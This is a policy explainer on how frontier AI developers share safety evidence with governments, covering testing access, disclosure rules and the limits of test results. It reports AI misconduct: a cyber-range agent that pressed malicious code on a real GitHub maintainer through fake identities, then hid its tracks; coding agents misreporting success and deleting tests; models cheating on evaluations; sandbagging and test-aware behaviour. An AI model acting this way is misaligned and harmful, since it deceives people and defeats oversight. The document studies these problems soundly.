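# How AI companies can help governments track model safety, and the limits of monitoring that companies design themselves

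## What governments need to know, and why companies hold the evidence

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments want to track how safe they are, partly because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and partly because models sometimes do things nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

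The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about its safety. It can share that evidence by letting government staff test the model, filing written reports, notifying officials of incidents, handing over internal measurements, or giving outside evaluators and auditors access. How far a government can rely on any of these depends on what its officials get to see, who selected it, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

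### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the "weights") when it makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a government would mainly want to know that the run is happening, how large it is, and when it will produce a usable model. Outsiders may notice a new data centre being built, but they cannot see what is running inside.

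Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. Developers show it worked examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, test it, and train it again until the results meet their specification. The company sees how intermediate versions fail and improve, which an outsider can't learn from the final scores. At this stage, a government would want to know what the model can do and how it behaves, before anyone depends on it. Developers then add other components, such as filters that block harmful requests and software that lets the model browse the web or run code, so testing the model alone may give a poor picture of the finished product.

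Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own operations. It can begin well before the model's release, and the model may never be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal version can differ from the public one. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Mythos Preview, among other cases. Anthropic used the model widely in-house during the later stages of its development and estimated an average fourfold gain in staff productivity.

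A company can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Interviewers for the same study asked AI researchers what labs would do with models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. This is a forecast from a small group, but if they are right, the model a government most needs to understand may be unavailable to customers. It would help the government to know who may use the model, how long it works without a human steering it, how many of its changes to the training code a person reviews, and what has gone wrong so far.

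Once a model is released, anyone can try it through a website or a programming interface, or by downloading the weights if the company publishes them. Officials then want to know whether its safeguards hold up in public use. The developer keeps updating the product and holds the logs of how people use it. It cannot recall published weights, so a warning about an open-weight model is of little use unless it arrives before release. Meanwhile, the developer is working on the next model, often with help from the current one. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

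### What outsiders can see

A government needs to find out five things across these stages. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison of released and internal models and on the disclosures Charnock and colleagues propose.

| What a government wants to know | What outsiders can see | What only the company can see |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | How the released version performs in anyone's tests | What unreleased and helpful-only versions can do |
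| How does it behave? | Users' reports and researchers' experiments | Full usage logs, and conduct when the model has access to internal code and training systems |
| Do its safeguards work? | Whether attacks on the public product succeed | How the company monitors its internal models, and the results of its own attempts to defeat that monitoring |
| What has gone wrong? | Incidents that reach a victim, a researcher or the press | Near misses, and incidents that stay inside the company's network |
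| How fast is the next model coming? | Release dates and published scores | Training runs in progress, the division of computing power, and how much of the research AI is doing |

Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers publish, and journalists and competitors look for faults. They have no such evidence about internal models, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where a manufacturer must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. European law partly closes this gap by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most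 advanced models, but the Commission still relies on the developer for that information.

A government would still be at a disadvantage if a company handed over its model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which examines legal disputes, lists seven advantages that AI companies have over the people requesting evidence from them. Access to the model and its training data gets most of the attention, but neither is enough to show how a system behaves in practice. The main evidence of that is the record of its use after deployment, which the company keeps. Companies also have more of the expertise, computing power and software tools needed to interpret the model, data and records.

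Companies have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a big shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get round them. They propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. They also concede that a company may fear regulators will dislike what they find, a less respectable worry that this arrangement does not remove. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a passage for security or out of embarrassment.

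### The public bodies and the rules so far

Four public bodies receive much of the information that companies share. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and briefs policymakers on the risks. The EU AI Office, described on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page as the centre of EU AI governance, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services has a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration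 Center* page where developers confidentially report critical safety incidents and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

CAISI has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still not following the order in December. NIST now lists CAISI as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the same page still uses the older initials in places.

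These organisations are small for the job. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, but these include lawyers, economists and assistants, and its six units also cover health, robotics and innovation policy.

The rules they work under are recent:

- July 2023: seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
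- November 2023: the UK founded its institute after the Bletchley Park summit, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).
- 2 August 2025: the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, three weeks after the publication of a code of practice. This date and the next two come from Kwon and Casper.
- 29 September 2025: California's SB 53 became law.
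- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act became law.
- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, by the account of Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.
- 27 July 2026: amendments that widened the EU AI Office's role entered into force, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) records.
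- 2 August 2026: the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models.
- 29 September 2026: six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits.

### Claims, evidence and checks

A developer that says its new model will not give a novice useful help with making a chemical weapon is making a claim. The evidence for it might be transcripts of testers trying to get such help, with a record of which version they tested, which safeguards were switched on, and how long they kept trying. A check requires somebody else to examine that evidence or produce their own. Company publications often don't distinguish between the three, so readers can mistake a sentence such as "we tested the model extensively and found the risk to be low" for evidence and a check, when it is only a claim.

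CAISI's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, suggests what an outside check can add. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. When a model flagged a question as potentially dangerous, it still answered in most cases. A developer would have had little reason to look for that result, and even less reason to publicize it. However, such a test covers only the models that the testers can access.

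Independent verification is a check of a company's claim by someone the company does not control, using evidence the company did not select alone. A respected outside firm that reads only documents the company chose fails the second condition, and an internal audit team fails the first, even with full access to the company's servers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also require what they call an audit to rest on deep and secure access to non-public information. They doubt that publishing more could replace this access, since many of the important details are properly confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

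Current practice mostly falls short of the definition. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what is published and how people interpret the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, describes an alternative to both self-policing and detailed state control. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims, though this verification is harder to deliver than the companies' part.

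A company's own testing still has value. The developer knows its model best, and the disclosures of summer 2026 show that companies sometimes report facts that damage them. But those disclosures don't show how many similar events went unreported.

Any arrangement for sharing evidence should be judged by whether the information is accurate and complete, whether it arrives in time to act on, and whether someone else can check it.

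An honest company can still report inaccurate results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so even a careful company can report a genuine score that misrepresents its model. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether results are complete, because they can't tell when one has been left out. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

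Governments need up-to-date information because the models keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, but California's default interval for summaries of internal risk is three months. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in either of the 2025 state laws. Both laws require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data.

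Doing well on all four at once is difficult. An incident notice that a company sends within a day will probably contain mistakes that a month's investigation would have corrected. A deep audit can answer more questions, but by the time the auditors finish, the company may be using a different model. The details that would make a safeguard easiest to check are often the most useful to an attacker.

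## Giving government evaluators access to models

When a developer lets government staff test a model, officials can gather their own evidence instead of relying on the company's. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the EU AI Act, but CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers to offer it. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that those partnerships were continuing on updated terms. Meta was not among the five companies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models the public had never used.

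### How a government test works

Access starts with an agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. NIST's announcement outlines CAISI's agreements, which cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments.

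President Trump added a second route in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model. Since only cyber capabilities count, the scheme could miss a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements if the company offered it.

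A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could allow only three and still meet the terms. The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14.

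The developer has to decide which version of the model to give evaluators. An early version gives them more time for testing, but further training may change how the model behaves. If they test the finished model, their results apply to the product itself, but the company has little time to fix any problems they find.

Government evaluators ideally need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The first test shows whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help, and the second shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around the safeguards. If evaluators have only the public version and it refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the response. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI can also switch off developers' cyber classifiers,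 which are filters that block help with hacking.

The order covers access to models but does not mention documents or staff. Testers need both, because they can easily set up an unfamiliar model badly and underestimate what it can do. The developer would save them time by sharing its own results and configuration notes and providing an engineer to answer questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more, including training processes, how computing power is allocated, governance records and interviews with staff.

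After testing, the findings circulate mainly inside government. Evaluators from several agencies may take part in CAISI's work, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, gives regular feedback. Under the order, officials share benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers don't have to act on the assessments. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and the order expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence or clearance before release.

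The government has acted much more forcefully outside these arrangements. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to this as a long-term default. Cooperating with testers may prevent a ban, but a company that expects bad results to cause one has a reason to withhold the model that most needs testing.

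### What testers can find with each kind of access

Researchers describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see.

| Access | What testers see | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and actions | Tasks it can complete, and attacks that get past its safeguards | Whether a failure came from inability, a filter or a poor prompt |
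| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the model's written reasoning or a filter's decisions | Why an attempt failed, and whether the reasoning mentions a test | Anything that the written reasoning leaves out |
| White-box | The weights, and the activity inside the model as it runs | Abilities that reappear after retraining, and internal signs that the model recognises a test | How the company uses and monitors the model |

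In black-box testing, one success proves that a model can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, since a more skilled tester might have succeeded. White-box access helps because testers who have the weights can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse, and then see how well it performs. They can also study its internal activity, though researchers still have trouble interpreting it.

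The version of the model that evaluators test matters as much as the kind of access they have. A black-box tester using a model with its safeguards removed may learn more about dangerous abilities than a grey-box tester using the public product. Readers can therefore learn very little from an announcement that a government "had access" to a model unless it includes both the version and the kind of access.

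Companies have a serious reason to be careful with white-box access, because stolen weights can't be recovered and every copy on another organisation's computers gives thieves another target. The June order allows for cybersecurity, insider-risk and confidentiality protections, which may reassure some developers. Testers could also work on the company's own machines, but then the company could watch what they were trying. NIST's announcement refers to models without safeguards but doesn't mention weights.

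### Two British tests

UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on two kinds of task. One was "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The other, The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

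Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings. No model could complete tasks of that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps made the test more informative, because recording only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero and hidden how far it got.

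The second test produced more important evidence because it went wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) to compare a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

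On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

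UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert readers. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 also sent real people files meant to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code, and planted instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

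The institute's own choices explain part of this. Staff had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went beyond the intended scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI found no resulting harm, and has not established when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. White-box access might help answer this, because researchers could look inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test.

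Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited customers for defensive security work, so the institute could fairly say that the public had no access to what it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that these customers' version lacks the safety classifiers in Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model. The test conditions may therefore have been closer to what some customers use than to what the public uses.

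UK AISI published this evidence, which no company chose, even though it reflects badly on two companies and on the institute itself. The institute plans an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. However, the institute's staff found the behaviour through general security monitoring rather than the evaluation itself, which they had designed to compare two ranges. Without the Tor traffic, they might have recorded the scores without investigating further.

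### What governments add

Developers employ capable biologists and security researchers, but most of them don't know what intelligence agencies know. An official who has studied secret weapons programmes may know at which step people trying to make a particular weapon usually fail, and so whether a model's answer would help them with it. The company may be unable to write a question that tests for this, and officials may not want to share one because it could reveal what they know. Similarly, the NSA has information about foreign hackers' methods that it would not want to share. CAISI's agreements allow for this by supporting tests in classified environments.

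Governments can also give rival companies' models the same private test, as CAISI and Scale AI did with their chemistry benchmark. A company can rarely get access to a competitor's unreleased model. Governments can also help others prepare for a new model's capabilities. The June order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches. If a test shows that a new model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, hospitals and banks could receive patches before attackers can use the model.

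However, nobody outside government can check a classified finding, and a developer told only the conclusion may struggle to work out what to fix.

### Who can stop a test

A voluntary test needs the company's consent, and the company's home government may also interfere. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". The companies did not object. Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

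The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with the institute early, but they don't have to. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 deceive real people in July, but because of the interruption, by late September it could not fully examine the next version to find out whether Anthropic had fixed the problem.

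The US centre, now called CAISSI, is in a weaker position than its British counterpart. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

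Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right. A bigger budget would pay for more tests, but those tests wouldn't help the public much if the centre couldn't publish results that embarrassed the administration or a company.

### Short tests and secret rules

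Testers need many attempts to find rare behaviour. In the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs. If that were its true rate and the runs were independent, a tester with time for only ten runs would miss the behaviour about three times in four. The 30-day window also has to cover setting up the model, reading the transcripts, and any repairs and retesting. UK AISI needed days to go through 122 runs even after it knew what to look for.

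Outsiders can't judge how well the American scheme deals with this, because the administration has kept the rules secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its release. Large companies had seen a preview that most open-source developers had not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

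The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. These reasons seem weaker for the rules about how long a test lasts, who receives the findings and what happens after a bad result. While those rules stay secret, a company can truthfully announce that its model went through government testing without customers knowing what the testing involved.

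CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests apparently wants it to be stronger.

### Models that never reach release

Testing models only at release would miss the strongest ones if companies keep those for internal use. Half of the AI researchers who gave interviewers a clear answer expected labs to do this with models capable of AI research. An internal model can still be dangerous, because staff can give it access that no customer's copy would have.

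The 30-day period in the June order is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if a company has no such plan. The more alarming a company finds its own model, the more likely it is to keep the model internal, where officials are less likely to test it. Meanwhile, the company's staff may be using the model to write code and run experiments. After its July test, AISI warned that capable agents working inside a research setting could cause harm by exceeding their authority, even if nobody was trying to misuse them.

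A company can volunteer an internal model for evaluation. CAISI's first 40 evaluations included unreleased models, and the order lets developers ask about models still in development. But officials can hardly request a test of a model they don't know exists.

A trigger based on capability would close part of this gap. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends that outside evaluators verify company reports on "near-frontier" models. These models are general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, and they include research prototypes that a company never intends to sell. The proposal concerns how much of a model's reasoning happens where nobody can read it, but a testing agreement could use the same threshold. The company would still be the first to know that a model had crossed it. To check the reports in its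 proposal, Redwood suggests that the outside evaluators interview employees and that staff have a way to alert the evaluators to false claims.

An agreement could instead require a test before a model first gets access to the company's code or training systems. It is easier to tell when that happens than when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the test would come before the model could do much damage there. Either trigger would require testing many more models, and retesting them as further training changed them, which would be difficult for a centre with a budget of $10 million a year.

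## What a test result can and cannot show

Officials learn more when a model fails a safety test, which shows that it can fail, than when it passes. A model that passes may be safe, but the test may also have been too short, the testers may have set the model up badly, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. The company may also have released a different version from the one tested. These problems affect government tests as well as company tests, so even a government that could test every important model would still have to interpret the results.

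### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose a model fails at a task with probability *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible when testers see no failures. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

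The table applies the rule to a model that handles ten million tasks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Testers can ask a chatbot 100,000 short questions fairly cheaply, but they can't easily simulate that many attacks on a company network. If UK AISI had spent all 122 runs of its July test on one model and seen nothing wrong, the limit would still have been about 2.5%.

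Small tests can catch common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. At a rate of 2%, 150 realistic trials would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one case. Governments also worry about much rarer failures that do much more damage, and 150 trials would probably miss those.

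The rule also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use, which is rarely true. In a thousand trials, testers may have run 50 prompts 20 times each. If the model responds to a prompt in much the same way every time, the testers have only about 50 pieces of evidence, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Failures in real use are not independent of each other, because attackers look for a request that works, repeat it and tell other people. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so one discovery can cause thousands of failures in an afternoon. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would withstand deliberate attacks.

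In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers try to make the test sample more realistic by taking real conversations from a recent model, removing identifying details, and having the new model respond from the same starting point. This brings the test closer to ordinary use, but past conversations can't include what people will first try with a more capable model. Only the developer has these records, so a government using the method would have to accept the company's sample or get permission to draw its own.

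### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers choose its instructions, give it tools and time, and sometimes train it on examples of the task. If they do this badly, officials may conclude that the model can't do something dangerous that a more patient user could get it to do.

In an experiment led by UK AISI, Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) retrained models on a single correct demonstration of a test question. Some models improved even though nobody had trained them to hide anything, so the ordinary test had understated what they could do.

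Scores can also be too high. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). Those correct answers were poor evidence of skill at searching the web.

METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release. METR had fairly good access, since OpenAI had supplied a setup guide, the model's raw reasoning, and both the final version and one with its guardrails removed. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored these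 attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them as failures could hide tasks it was able to do without cheating.

Even a pass earned without cheating may mean less than it seems to. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests.

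For dangerous abilities, the safest way to read a score is usually as a minimum, provided that the testers have checked for cheating.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this, or the behaviour could emerge by accident. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier findings that leading models can do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance, and that some models have underperformed strategically without being instructed to. The second finding comes from scenarios that researchers built to see whether models would scheme, so it doesn't show how often models underperform on purpose in practice.

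Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

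In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models, and it classified two correctly. If it had declared all five models honest, it would have been right about three.

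The retraining itself worked better than this score suggests. One correct demonstration restored every sandbagging model to full performance. But because retraining sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, the blue team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This may not matter much to a government that mainly wants to know what a model can do, since the restored score measures that regardless of why the original score was low. Testers can retrain the model only if the company lets them, and they need an example of a correct answer, which officials may hesitate to write if the subject is weapons.

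The experiment was small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same base model. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. A model that started sandbagging without such training might reveal it in its written reasoning, or it might be harder to retrain than these two were.

Other ways of detecting sandbagging are not yet reliable. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested a method from clinical psychology. Someone who scores much worse than random guessing on a multiple-choice test probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. When researchers told small language models to do badly, the models didn't show this pattern. Probes, which are used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better than transcript reading in the auditing game but also raised false alarms. According to *Eliciting sandbagged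 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes' results vary between models, and they generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score reflects how reliably it rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

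Li and colleagues consider this an upper limit on what models notice, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Models can also tell which kind of test they are taking. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave carefully in alignment tests and still score well on ability tests.

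Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and experiments on whether it does have had mixed results. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

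*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would otherwise respect.

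These two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the test's purpose. If the purpose is what matters, testers who want to correct for awareness have to measure its effect on each model rather than assume that every model behaves better when it knows someone is watching.

Companies don't always publish how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed these choices, or whether it made them safer. Without that estimate, a reader knows that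 the audit is less reliable than it looks but not how far to adjust its conclusions. Awareness may make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

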